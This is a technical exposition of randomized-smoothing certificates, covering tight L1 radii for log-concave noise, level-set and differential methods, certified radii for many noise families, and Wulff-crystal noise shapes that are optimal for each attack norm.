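The Gaussian, Laplace and uniform certificates are instances of one theorem, which Yang and colleagues proved. It applies to noise whose coordinates are independent and share one distribution that is symmetric about zero and log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm, plotted as a curve, is straight or bends downwards. Such a density has a single peak or plateau, and its tails fall at least as fast as an exponential. Let F(t) be the probability that one coordinate of the noise is below t. Then the tight L1 radius is

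R = F⁻¹(ρ).

In other words, the radius is the value that a single coordinate of the noise stays below with probability ρ.

The same kind of base classifier as for Laplace noise shows that the radius can't be larger than F⁻¹(ρ). It changes its label where the first coordinate of the noise equals F⁻¹(ρ), so its top-class probability is ρ, and an attack of size F⁻¹(ρ) lowers that probability to 1/2. This argument uses only symmetry, so F⁻¹(ρ) is an upper limit on the L1 radius for any symmetric noise. If the coordinates are also independent and log-concave, the radius equals this limit.

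Proving that requires showing that no other base classifier fails sooner. Let h be the density of one coordinate. If the attacker shifts the first coordinate by r, the likelihood ratio is h(z₁ − r)/h(z₁). For a log-concave density, this ratio never decreases as z₁ increases. The greedy rule can therefore fill the worst region from the far end inwards, and the region's boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to the attack.

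For attacks that use several coordinates, Yang and colleagues tracked the competitors' share as the noise moves in tiny steps. When the share is p, a tiny step can raise it by at most h per unit of L1 distance, where h is the density at a wall with probability p behind it. As with Laplace noise, steps along a single coordinate raise the share the most. The share therefore cannot rise from 1 − ρ to 1/2 over a distance shorter than F⁻¹(ρ), which is the distance needed when the noise moves straight towards the wall.

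The three known radii follow by inverting the distribution function:

| Noise | F(t) for t between 0 and the edge of the noise | R = F⁻¹(ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (t + λ)/(2λ) | 2λ(ρ − 1/2) |
| Laplace | 1 − ½·e^(−t/λ) | −λ·ln(2(1 − ρ)) |
| Gaussian | Φ(t/σ) | σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ) |

The first form of the theorem assumes a continuous density, so it does not cover the uniform density, which drops abruptly to zero at the faces of the cube. Yang and colleagues extended the proof to densities with jumps.

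The theorem also gives certificates for distributions between these three. The density proportional to exp(−|z/λ|^k), with k at least 1, is Laplace at k = 1 and Gaussian at k = 2, and it approaches the uniform density as k grows. At ρ = 0.9, for example, the radius is 1.28 times the noise level for Gaussian noise, 1.34 times for k = 4, and 1.39 times for uniform noise.

Without log-concavity the rule can overstate the radius. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + z²)), has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. At ρ = 0.9, the rule would give a radius of 3.08. But a base classifier could return the competing label only when the first coordinate of the noise lies within 1 of the point 2.48. Before the shift this interval has probability 0.1, which matches ρ = 0.9. A shift of 2.48 centres the noise on the interval and raises its probability to one half, so the vote is tied well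 before 3.08. The worst region is no longer a half-space, because far out in a heavy tail the shift hardly changes the density, and the ratio of the shifted density to the original falls back towards 1. Yang and colleagues derived a separate formula for densities that are log-convex on either side of zero.

Independence matters too, as Levine and Feizi showed with a counterexample in which two uniform coordinates always take the same value.

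### The three noises at equal strength

At a noise level of σ, uniform noise has λ = √3·σ and Laplace noise has λ = σ/√2. With σ = 1, the certified L1 radii are:

| ρ | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | **0.35** |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 | **0.87** |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.14 | **1.39** |
| 0.95 | **1.64** | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | **2.77** | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | **4.39** | 1.73 |
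| 0.99993 | 3.8 | **6.3** | 1.73 |

Uniform noise certifies the largest radius up to a ρ of about 0.93, Gaussian noise from there to about 0.95, and Laplace noise above that. In the last row, which corresponds to 100,000 unanimous votes, the Laplace radius is more than 3.5 times the uniform radius.

The centre of the distribution determines the order at low ρ. When ρ is only slightly above one half, the wall stands close to the input, and the radius is approximately

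R ≈ (ρ − 1/2)/h(0),

where h(0) is the density of one coordinate at zero. A high peak is a disadvantage, because a small shift then carries a lot of probability across the wall. At σ = 1 the central density is 0.71 for Laplace noise, 0.40 for Gaussian noise and 0.29 for uniform noise. Each percentage point of ρ above one half therefore adds about 0.014, 0.025 and 0.035 to the radius respectively.

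No log-concave noise with independent coordinates can improve on the uniform figure. Each coordinate's density never exceeds its value at zero, and for a given value there, the variance is smallest when the probability is spread evenly at that height around zero. The uniform distribution therefore has the lowest possible central density for a fixed variance. Yang and colleagues proved more generally, without assuming independence, that the best level sets against L1 attacks are cubes when the vote is close.

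When ρ is high, the decision boundary is far from the input, so the radius depends on the tail of the noise distribution. Laplace noise has the heaviest tail of the three and gives the largest radius, because the boundary must be furthest away for the probability beyond it to fall to 1 − ρ. Uniform noise has no tail, so its radius cannot exceed √3·σ.

### What the formulas leave open

The table compares the radii at the same σ and ρ, but a developer chooses σ, and ρ depends on how well the network handles the noise.

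On an image where Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 gives ρ = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. Uniform noise with the same σ and ρ certifies only 0.85, but the developer can enlarge the cube. Uniform noise reaches 1.16 at σ = 0.69 if ρ stays at 0.99, at σ = 0.84 if the extra noise lowers ρ to 0.9, and at σ = 1.12 if ρ falls to 0.8. It certifies a larger radius than Gaussian noise on this image only if the network still classifies the image correctly often enough at the higher noise level.

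More noise lowers accuracy, so increasing it helps only up to a point. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the average certified radius of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images kept rising with σ, from 0.34 to 1.80. But the average over all images, counting misclassified images as zero, peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

Networks can also reach different values of ρ under different noises of the same σ. To certify a radius equal to σ, the base classifier needs a ρ of 79% under uniform noise, 84% under Gaussian noise and 88% under Laplace noise. A much lower ρ under uniform noise could cancel this advantage. Yang and colleagues instead found that their convolutional networks reached a higher ρ under uniform noise, and they attributed more of the measured gain to easier training than to the larger radius at a given ρ.

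Networks trained only on clean images do badly under either noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which still uses the Laplace and uniform certificates as its L1 baselines, reports that such networks reached certified accuracies of only 9% to 13% on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.5 to 3, close to guessing.

The ranking can also depend on how the noise is applied. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) set several noise distributions to variance 1 and then gave different coordinates different amounts of noise. In its tests, Laplace noise adjusted in this way offered the best trade-off between certified accuracy and radius against L1 attacks. Fixing the variance before this adjustment may have put uniform noise at a disadvantage, because its maximum certified radius can increase only if the cube is larger.

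## Computing a certificate for any noise: the level-set and differential methods

Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise all have worst regions with a simple outline, such as a half-space or part of a cube. Most other densities do not. Take noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), which has spherical level sets like Gaussian noise but a fatter tail. For a shift v, the Neyman–Pearson rule selects the points where the likelihood ratio q(z − v)/q(z) is at least some threshold τ. For this density they are the points with

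‖z‖₂ − ‖z − v‖₂ ≥ λ·ln τ.

The boundary of this region is one half of a hyperboloid and curves around the centre of the shifted noise. For a power-law density such as (1 + ‖z‖₂)^(−a) and a threshold above 1, the region is a closed oval.

Computing the region's probability directly requires integrating the density over a curved body in thousands of dimensions, and repeating this for other thresholds and shifts. Yang and colleagues found two ways to avoid this integral. Their level-set method computes the growth function exactly, but only for noise with very symmetric level sets. Their differential method works for many more densities and usually yields a formula, though the radius may be smaller than the best possible.

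### Slicing the worst region

A density over two dimensions can be pictured as a hill, with its level sets as contour lines. The superlevel set U_t contains all points where the density is at least t, like the land at or above height t. Its boundary, ∂U_t, is the level set where the density equals t.

On a single level set, it is easy to tell which points belong to the worst region. The density before the shift is t at each of them, so the likelihood ratio is at least τ exactly where q(z − v) ≥ τt. These are the points inside U_{τt} once that set has moved by v. The slice of the worst region at height t is therefore

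∂U_t ∩ (U_{τt} + v),

the part of one level set that lies inside a shifted copy of another superlevel set. For spherical noise, it is the part of a sphere that lies inside a ball with a different centre.

The probability of the whole region is the sum over all slices. Each slice needs a weight, because level sets are close together where the density is steep and far apart where it is flat. The layer between heights t and t + dt has thickness dt/‖∇q(z)‖₂ at the point z, where ∇q is the gradient of the density. Multiplying by the density t gives

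q(U) = ∫₀^∞ ∫ t/‖∇q(z)‖₂ dz dt,

where the inner integral runs over the slice at height t. The probability after the shift has the same form. Measured from the new centre of the noise, its slices are the parts of ∂U_t that lie outside U_{t/τ} − v.

For spherical noise, the inner integral has a simple solution. Suppose that the slice is a sphere of radius s and that the centre of the other ball, of radius b, lies at a distance r. The share of the sphere's surface outside the ball is

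W(s, b, r) = B(((s + r)² − b²)/(4rs)),

where B is the distribution function of a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. This distribution describes how far a random point on a sphere lies along a given direction. Averaging W over the random length s of the noise is then a one-dimensional integral, which a computer evaluates quickly even when d is in the thousands.

For Gaussian noise, the other ball cuts every sphere at the same distance along v. The cuts therefore all lie in one hyperplane, and the method returns the familiar half-space.

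### Building and using the table

The method does not usually yield a formula for the radius. Yang and colleagues instead reverse the calculation and find, for each radius in a list, the smallest top-class probability that certifies it:

1. Shift the noise by the radius r along the first coordinate.
2. Find the threshold τ at which the worst region has probability 1/2 after the shift. A binary search works because raising τ shrinks the region.
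3. Compute the region's probability p before the shift, and store the pair (r, p).

If the competing classes start with a combined probability of at most p, no shift of length r can raise it above one half. Certifying radius r therefore requires ρ to be at least 1 − p.

In three dimensions, the Beta distribution is uniform and one can work the integrals out by hand. For the density exp(−‖z‖₂), with λ = 1, they give these entries:

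| Radius r | Threshold τ | Probability p before the shift | ρ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.271 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 0.126 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 4.70 | 0.053 | 0.947 |

To certify an image, the program looks up the largest listed radius whose p is at least 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the other classes have a total probability of 0.1. This is below the value of p at radius 2, which is 0.126, but above the value at the next radius, which is 0.053, so the certified radius is 2. The exact radius is a little larger, but rounding down keeps the certificate valid, and a finer list of radii can make the loss arbitrarily small.

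The table depends on the noise and the dimension but not on the network or the image, so one table works for a whole dataset. The published code of Yang and colleagues stores such tables, and its certification function takes only the attack norm and the lower confidence limit on ρ as inputs.

### Why the level sets must be symmetric

The level-set integrals are exact for any single shift v, but a certificate must cover every shift in the attack ball. With spherical noise and L2 attacks, all directions are equivalent, so checking the first coordinate is enough. Without such symmetry, another direction may give a smaller radius, so the result for one direction is only an upper bound.

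Symmetry also makes it feasible to measure the slices. The intersection of a sphere and a ball is a cap, and cubes are similarly manageable, but two shifted copies of an irregular shape can have a very complicated intersection.

Later work has relied on the same symmetry. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies the level-set method to a family of exponential Gaussian distributions because they keep the spherical symmetry of Gaussian noise. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) computes a certificate from votes under several noises, and the worst region has a separate threshold for each noise. Fitting these thresholds is generally a hard optimization problem. But if the smoothing noise is spherical and the additional noises are Gaussian, rotating the region around the attack direction leaves it unchanged.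 Whether a point lies in the region then depends only on its position along that direction and its distance from that axis, so sampling in two dimensions is enough.

### Adding up tiny shifts

The differential method starts from a shift so small that the change in probability is proportional to its length. For a region U of probability p, Yang and colleagues define

Φ(p) is the supremum of lim_{r→0} (q(U − rv) − p)/r over all regions U with q(U) = p and all directions v with ‖v‖ = 1.

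Φ(p) is the fastest rate at which a region of probability p can grow as the noise begins to move, per unit of distance in the attack norm. (In this section, Φ always means this growth rate, not the Gaussian distribution function that shares the letter.)

Now suppose that the attacker moves the input in a straight line, and let p be the competitors' share at some point along the way. It starts at 1 − ρ and grows at a rate of at most Φ(p). Raising it by a small amount dp therefore takes a distance of at least dp/Φ(p), and raising it all the way to one half takes at least

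R = ∫ dp/Φ(p), from p = 1 − ρ to p = 1/2.

The same reasoning gives the shortest possible time for a car journey from the speed limits along the road. No perturbation smaller than R can bring the competitors' combined probability to one half, so R is a valid certified radius. It holds for every attack direction because Φ already allows for the worst one.

Φ is much easier to find than the full growth function, because it depends on the gradient of one density instead of the ratio of two. If the density is proportional to exp(−ψ(z)) and the noise starts to move in the direction v, the density at z grows at the relative rate v·∇ψ(z). The fastest-growing region of probability p consists of the points where this rate is highest, and Φ(p) is the integral of the rate times the density over that region.

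As before, only the corners of the attack ball matter. For L1 attacks these are the shifts that change a single coordinate, and for L∞ attacks they are the shifts that move every coordinate up or down by the same amount.

With Laplace noise, if the attacker moves the first coordinate upwards, the density grows at the relative rate 1/λ wherever z₁ is positive and falls at the same rate wherever it is negative. A region of probability p ≤ 1/2 can fit entirely within the half where the density grows, so Φ(p) = p/λ. Integrating λ/p from 1 − ρ to 1/2 gives the tight Laplace radius, −λ·ln(2(1 − ρ)).

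A uniform density has zero gradient inside the cube but jumps at the faces, so Yang and colleagues add a separate term for the jumps. As the cube moves along one coordinate, its leading face adds probability at the rate 1/(2λ) for every p, and the integral gives a certified radius of 2λ(ρ − 1/2).

### Noise with a maximum norm in the exponent

The method also gives certificates for noise distributions that had no known radius. For example, Yang and colleagues derive a radius against L1 attacks for noise with density proportional to exp(−‖x‖∞/λ). Its level sets are cubes, as with uniform noise, but its tail extends to infinity.

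The density depends only on the largest coordinate in absolute value. Moving the noise along the first coordinate therefore changes the density only at points where the first coordinate is the largest:

| Points | Probability | Relative growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate largest and positive | 1/(2d) | 1/λ |
| Another coordinate largest | 1 − 1/d | 0 |
| First coordinate largest and negative | 1/(2d) | −1/λ |

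The greedy rule first puts all the growing points into the region. If p is larger than 1/(2d), the rest of the region consists of points where nothing changes and which add nothing to the rate. For p between 1/(2d) and 1/2, therefore,

Φ(p) = 1/(2dλ),

and integrating the reciprocal gives

R = 2dλ(ρ − 1/2).

This formula holds for ρ up to 1 − 1/(2d), which is 0.99984 on CIFAR-10. Above that value, the competitors' initial share is too small to include all the growing points, so Φ(p) falls to p/λ and the radius becomes λ(d − 1) + λ·ln(1/(2d(1 − ρ))).

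For a fixed λ, the factor d makes the radius grow with dimension, but the noise grows just as fast. The largest coordinate of a noise vector is typically about dλ, so a noise level of σ requires λ ≈ √3·σ/d. Substituting this gives R ≈ 2√3·σ(ρ − 1/2), the radius for uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, the two radii differ by about 0.05% at the same σ.

For L∞ attacks, the same noise has a different Φ. The attacker changes every coordinate, so the largest one always moves and is equally likely to grow or shrink in absolute value. The density therefore rises at the rate 1/λ with probability 1/2 and falls otherwise, as for Laplace noise against L1 attacks. This gives a radius of −λ·ln(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 1, d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.9, the radius is about 0.0009, compared with 1.38 for L1 attacks.

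### How much the differential method gives away

The differential method lets the worst region change at every step of an attack, whereas a real base classifier stays fixed. When the noise coordinates are independent and log-concave, the same half-space is the worst region at every step, so the radius is exact.

For the density exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), the worst region changes as the noise moves. The growth rate at a point depends only on the angle between z and the direction of the attack, so the fastest-growing region at each moment is a cone with its tip at the centre of the noise. The tip moves with the noise, so no fixed classifier can match the cone at every moment. The true worst region is the hyperboloid found earlier.

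In three dimensions, averaging over the cone gives Φ(p) = p(1 − p)/λ, and hence R = λ·ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). At the four values of ρ in the earlier table, the two methods compare as follows:

| ρ | Exact radius | Differential radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.498 |
| 0.729 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.874 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 0.947 | 3 | 2.88 |

The loss is below half a percent near a tie and about 4% at the largest radius.

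Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison in other dimensions with the density exp(−√d·‖x‖₂), where the factor √d keeps the noise in each coordinate at a similar size as d changes. When they plotted the radius against ρ, the differential method was very slightly loose at d = 2 and d = 4. At d = 32 and d = 1,024, they could not tell the curves apart.

The gap closes because nearly all of this noise lies close to one large sphere in high dimensions. A shift of ordinary size is tiny compared with the sphere's radius, so a cone and a hyperboloid cut almost the same cap from the sphere. The published plots cover only this density, but Yang and colleagues report that the two methods give almost identical certificates in high dimensions for every distribution that both can handle.

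In practice, then, the choice depends mainly on the level sets and on whether Φ leads to a convenient integral:

| | Level-set method | Differential method |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Table of radii | Usually a formula or a single integral |
| Accuracy | Exact for symmetric noise | Safe, exact for some families |
| Noise covered | Spherical or cubical level sets | Most densities with a gradient, and some with jumps |
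| A single direction checked | Upper limit on the radius | Not enough unless the directions are equivalent |

The differential method also works when the noise doesn't match the attack norm. Yang and colleagues point out that the f-divergence bounds of the time could certify exp(−‖x‖_p) noise only against Lp attacks, while their method certifies Laplace noise against L∞ attacks.

### Radii for other families

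Yang and colleagues used the two methods to derive certificates for many distributions. In the selection below, β is the (1 − ρ)-quantile of a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2, and g is the ρ-quantile of the standard Gaussian distribution.

| Noise density, up to a constant | Attack | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) | L1 | 2dλ(ρ − 1/2) |
| exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) | L∞ | −λ·ln(2(1 − ρ)) |
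| ‖x/λ‖∞^(−j) · exp(−‖x/λ‖∞^k) | L1 | (2dλ/(d − 1)) · Γ((d − j)/k)/Γ((d − 1 − j)/k) · (ρ − 1/2) |
| Power law, (1 + ‖x‖∞/λ)^(−a) with a > d | L1 | (2dλ/(a − d)) · (ρ − 1/2) |
| exp(−‖x‖₂/λ) | L2 or L1 | λ(d − 1) · artanh(1 − 2β) |
| Power law, (1 + ‖x/λ‖₂^k)^(−a) | L2 | Table from the level-set method |
| Laplace, exp(−‖x‖₁/λ) | L∞ | About λg/√d |
| Pareto, the product of (1 + abs(xᵢ)/λ)^(−a−1) over all coordinates | L1 | λ · ((2ρ − 1)/a) · ₂F₁(1, a/(a + 1); (2a + 1)/(a + 1); (2ρ − 1)^(1 + 1/a)) |

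Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and ₂F₁ is the hypergeometric function, a power series that standard software can evaluate. The L1 formulas for cubical noise apply up to ρ = 1 − 1/(2d).

The third row includes two of the others as special cases. With j = 0 and k = 1, it is the noise from the worked example. As k grows, the density flattens inside the cube and drops more sharply at its surface, and the radius approaches the uniform distribution's radius, 2λ(ρ − 1/2). All the cubical families have an L1 radius proportional to ρ − 1/2, so for a given amount of noise these radii differ only in the constant.

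The exponent a of the cubical power law must exceed d. The volume at a distance s from the centre grows like s^(d−1), so with a smaller exponent the total probability would be infinite. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the density must therefore fall off faster than s^(−3072), which is much faster than the term "fat tail" usually suggests.

### What determines the radius in high dimensions

To compare the families, Yang and colleagues set d = 3,072 and σ = 1 and plotted the radius against ρ. Their formulas give these L1 radii at ρ = 0.9:

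| Noise | Level sets | L1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Cubes | 1.39 |
| exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) | Cubes | 1.38 |
| Power law with a = d + 100 | Cubes | 1.36 |
| Power law with a = d + 10 | Cubes | 1.18 |
| ‖x‖∞^(−2972) · exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) | Cubes | 1.36 |
| ‖x‖∞^(−3070) · exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) | Cubes | 0.57 |
| Gaussian | Spheres | 1.28 |
| exp(−‖x‖₂/λ) | Spheres | 1.28 |
| Laplace | Cross-polytopes | 1.14 |
| Pareto with a = 3 | Stars with points along the axes | 0.45 |

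Noises that concentrate around the same level set have nearly the same certified radius, even when their densities look very different. For example, the Gaussian density is flat at the centre and exp(−‖x‖₂/λ) has a sharp peak there, but in 3,072 dimensions almost no noise vector falls near the centre. Both noises lie close to a sphere of radius √d. Their certified radii nearly match because the integrals in the level-set method mostly add up slices near that sphere, and these slices are almost the same for both. Pareto noise with a very large exponent has the same certified radii as Laplace noise because both concentrate around a cross-polytope.

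Among noises that do concentrate, Yang and colleagues found that the shape of the level set had the greatest influence on the radius.

Noises that spread over many level sets give smaller certified radii. For cubical noise, one can calculate the loss by treating the distribution as a mixture of uniform cubes of different sizes. A cube of half-side s adds to the competitors' share at the rate 1/(2s), so Φ is the average of 1/(2s) over the mixture. Small cubes raise this average far more than large ones lower it, so for a fixed σ the average is lowest when all the cubes have the same size, which is uniform noise. Under the density with ‖x‖∞^(−2972), the largest coordinate typically varies by about 10%, and the radius is only 1.5% smaller than for uniform noise. With the exponent −3070, the variation is about 70% and the radius is smaller by more than half.

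That factor ‖x‖∞^(−j) makes the density infinite at the centre. In the plots, adding such a singularity only reduced the radius. Yang and colleagues therefore saw no support for the "soap-bubble hypothesis" of Zhang and colleagues, who proposed moving more of the noise towards the centre.

A fatter tail increased the radius only at high ρ, and only if the noise still concentrated around one level set. As ρ approaches 1, the radius for exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) noise grows without limit, while the radius for uniform noise stops at its λ. This difference has no practical value in 3,072 dimensions, because the extra growth starts only above ρ = 0.99984 and the exponential noise's λ is about 0.0006σ. Even after 100,000 unanimous votes, both noises certify a radius of about 1.73σ.

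## Wulff crystals: which noise shape suits which norm

In high dimensions, the shape of the noise's level sets affects the certified radius most, so Yang and colleagues looked for the best shape for each attack norm. They began with noise uniform on a set S of volume 1, fixing the volume because a larger copy of any set certifies a larger radius.

The greedy rule works here as it did for cubes. When the attacker shifts the noise by v, a competing share of p can grow to at most

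p + Vol((S + v) \ S),

where the second term is the volume of the part of the shifted set that lies outside the original. If S is convex and v is short, this part is a thin layer on the side of S that faces the shift. Its volume is approximately

‖v‖₂ · Vol(Π_v S),

where Π_v S is the shadow that S casts on a screen at right angles to v, in light that shines along v.

The attacker picks the shift that maximizes this product. For shifts of norm 1, the maximum is the growth rate Φ from the differential method. When the vote is close, the certified radius is about (ρ − 1/2)/Φ, so the best set is the one with the smallest Φ.

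### Three shapes against L1 attacks

Among two-dimensional shapes of area 1, the square has a side of 1, the disc has a diameter of 2/√π ≈ 1.13, and the diamond has a diagonal of √2 ≈ 1.41. If the attacker shifts the noise by r along an axis, the lost area is r times the height of the shape. If the attacker instead splits the budget equally between the two coordinates, the shift runs along a diagonal and has a Euclidean length of only r/√2.

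| Shape | Area lost, shift along an axis | Area lost, shift along a diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00r | 1.00r |
| Disc | 1.13r | 0.80r |
| Diamond | 1.41r | 0.71r |

With ρ = 0.55, the competing classes can gain 0.05 before the vote is tied. The certified L1 radius is therefore about 0.050 for the square, 0.044 for the disc and 0.035 for the diamond.

Against L1 attacks, the diamond is the worst of the three noise shapes, even though it matches the L1 ball and is the square turned by 45 degrees. Laplace noise has this diamond shape. The L1 ball extends furthest along the axes, so the attacker's longest shifts are in the directions where the diamond casts its widest shadow. The square casts its narrowest shadow along the axes. Its shadow is wider along the diagonals, but the attacker's shifts are shorter there, and the two effects cancel exactly.

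The penalty for the wrong shape grows with dimension. These are the loss rates Φ against L1 attacks at volume 1:

| Dimension | Cube | Ball | Cross-polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.61 | 2.63 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| Limit | 1 | √e ≈ 1.65 | e ≈ 2.72 |

The limits follow from the distribution of a single coordinate. For all three shapes, scaled to volume 1, the shadow along an axis has the same volume as the slice through the centre, and that volume is the density of one coordinate at zero. Each coordinate of the cube is uniform on an interval of length 1, so its density at zero is 1. As the dimension grows, a coordinate of the ball approaches a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√(2πe), whose density at zero is √e, and a coordinate of the cross-polytope approaches a Laplace variable with scale 1/(2e),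 whose density at zero is e.

### From crystal physics to noise

Physicists had studied a similar minimization since the nineteenth century. A crystal's surface has an energy per unit area that depends on the direction it faces. At equilibrium, a crystal of a given volume takes the shape with the lowest total surface energy. If the energy is the same in every direction, this shape is a sphere, as with a soap bubble. In 1901 George Wulff proposed a construction for the general case. Wulff's construction places a plane perpendicular to each direction, at a distance from the centre equal to the surface energy in that direction. The region inside all the planes has the shape of the crystal.

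Yang and colleagues replace the surface energy with a measure of how much an attack gains through each piece of surface. For a surface that faces in the direction n, it is

N(n) = the average of |⟨n, y⟩| over the vertices y of the attack ball.

The Wulff crystal is the unit ball of the norm dual to N. It consists of the points z for which ⟨z, x⟩ ≤ N(x) for every x, so it is the region that Wulff's planes enclose.

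The L1 ball in two dimensions has vertices (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), so N(x) = (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. Along the axes N is 1/2, and the four lines at that distance from the centre enclose a square of side 1. Along the diagonals N is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which is the distance from the centre to a corner of the square. The diagonal lines therefore touch the corners without cutting anything off, and the crystal is the square itself.

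In d dimensions, the L1 crystal is a cube. At volume 1 and d = 3,072, its surface area is 6,144, far more than the ball's (about 229) or the cross-polytope's (about 301). But the cube's faces all point along the axes, where N is lowest, at 1/d. The cross-polytope's faces point in the directions where N is highest, at 1/√d. Multiplying area by N gives a total of 2 for the cube, 3.3 for the ball and 5.4 for the cross-polytope. Each total is twice the shape's loss rate.

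For L2 attacks, every point on the boundary of the attack ball counts as a vertex. N is therefore the same in all directions, so the crystal is a sphere.

### Building a crystal from segments

If the attack ball has finitely many vertices, the Wulff crystal is simpler to build. Up to scale, it is the set of all sums of one point from each segment that joins the origin to a vertex. Such a sum of segments is a zonotope.

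The segments for L1 lie along the axes, and their sum is a cube. The L∞ ball in two dimensions is a square, so its segments lie along the two diagonals. Sliding one diagonal along the other gives a square standing on one corner. In three dimensions, the segments lie along the four long diagonals of a cube, and their sum is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with 12 rhombic faces. In higher dimensions, Yang and colleagues know of no simpler description than the zonotope itself.

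The two-dimensional answers suggest another guess, the ball of the dual norm: a cube for L1 and a cross-polytope for L∞. For L1 it is correct in every dimension, but for L∞ it fails from three dimensions onwards. Against L∞ attacks in three dimensions, the loss rates at volume 1 are:

| Shape | Loss rate |
|---|---|
| Rhombic dodecahedron (the crystal) | 1.89 |
| Ball | 2.09 |
| Octahedron (the dual ball) | 2.48 |
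| Cube (the attack's own ball) | 3.00 |

The cube does worst against L∞ attacks because the longest shifts of a given L∞ norm run along its main diagonals, the directions in which its projection is largest. Its loss rate in d dimensions is d. The dual ball, which is the L1 ball, is also worse than a sphere.

### Why no other shape does better

Yang and colleagues prove that the crystal minimizes Φ among all sets of the same volume with finite surface area, convex or not. The loss rate would not exist if the surface area were infinite.

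The proof replaces the worst attack with an average attack. The loss rate is a convex function of the shift, so its maximum over the attack ball is at a vertex and is at least as large as the average over all the vertices. That average is half the total of N over the surface of S, and a 1994 theorem by Brothers and Morgan shows that the crystal has the smallest total for its volume. The crystal also has the same symmetry as the attack ball, so it loses the same amount at every vertex, and its maximum loss equals its average. Any other shape of the same volume has a higher average, and therefore a higher maximum.

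The last step requires the vertices of the attack ball to be equivalent, meaning that some linear transformation of the ball onto itself carries any vertex to any other. The L1 and L∞ balls meet this condition, and rotations play the same role for the boundary points of the L2 ball. An L1 ball with a different limit for each coordinate also qualifies, and its crystal is a box with longer sides where the attacker may change more. The L3 ball does not qualify because it has no flat faces and its boundary points are not all equivalent, so the theorem gives no optimal noise shape for L3 attacks.

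For a set with holes or separate pieces, the shadow underestimates the loss. A line in the direction of the shift v may leave such a set several times, and each exit adds to the newly covered volume. The correct rate is the integral of max(0, ⟨n, v⟩) over the surface, where n is the outward unit normal. *Dilation volumes of sets of finite perimeter* (2017) studies this rate through the derivative of the covariogram, the volume that a set shares with a shifted copy of itself.

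The best shape is also unique. Only scaled and shifted copies of the crystal attain the minimum, apart from differences of zero volume, as DeMason (2024) recounts in *A Strong Form of the Quantitative Wulff Inequality for Crystalline Norms*. DeMason also proved that if the crystal is a polytope in three or more dimensions, any shape with nearly minimal surface energy must nearly coincide with it, and its surface must face in nearly the same directions. The closeness depends on a constant that varies with the crystal and the dimension, so the result gives no useful tolerance for 3,072 dimensions. A heuristic calculation by Yang and colleagues suggests that spheres become almost as good as the crystal against L∞ attacks as the dimension grows.

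### The theorem for general densities

A non-uniform density has a superlevel set for each height t, the region where the density is at least t, and the theorem extends to all of these sets at once. Two densities are level-equivalent if their superlevel sets have the same volume at every height. Reshaping a density's contours without changing the volume inside them can produce any level-equivalent density.

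Let the attack ball be a polytope of full dimension that is symmetric about the origin and has equivalent vertices. Take any probability density q₀ of bounded variation, a condition that allows jumps of limited total size and so includes uniform noise. The theorem of Yang and colleagues is then:

The density whose superlevel sets are concentric copies of the Wulff crystal has the smallest Φ(1/2) among all even densities of bounded variation that are level-equivalent to q₀.

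An even density has the same value at z and −z. When the smoothed classifier is barely right on an input, Φ(1/2) determines the certified radius, and crystal-shaped noise gives the largest one.

The theorem doesn't specify how the density should fall off from the centre, because level-equivalent densities all fall off in the same way. Yang and colleagues address this with a second bound, which compares crystal-shaped noises with one another:

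Φ(1/2) ≥ (d − 1)·C/m.

Here m is the average size of the noise, measured in the norm whose unit ball is the crystal, and C depends only on the crystal. Uniform noise on a cube exceeds the bound by about one part in nine million on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise, which has the right shape for L2 attacks, exceeds it by 0.016%. Once the noise has the right shape, changing how its density falls off gains almost nothing for a close vote in high dimensions.

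### When the vote is not close

For uniform noise, Φ(p) is the same at every p below one half, so (ρ − 1/2)/Φ is a safe radius at every ρ. The exact radius can be larger, because a disc or a diamond loses overlap with its shifted copy more slowly as the shift grows. With a unanimous vote in two dimensions, the exact L1 radii for shapes of area 1 are 0.50 for the square, 0.46 for the disc and 0.41 for the diamond, so the square still has the largest radius, but by a smaller margin than the formula gives.

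With other densities the order can reverse. Laplace noise of scale λ is level-equivalent to the cubical noise exp(−‖x‖∞/μ) when μ = λ/(d!)^(1/d), which is about λ/1132 on CIFAR-10. The formulas for these two noises give the following L1 radii, in units of λ:

| ρ | Cubical noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | **0.54** | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | **1.36** | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | **2.17** | 1.61 |
| 0.95 | **2.44** | 2.30 |
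| 0.99 | 2.66 | **3.91** |
| 0.999 | 2.71 | **6.21** |

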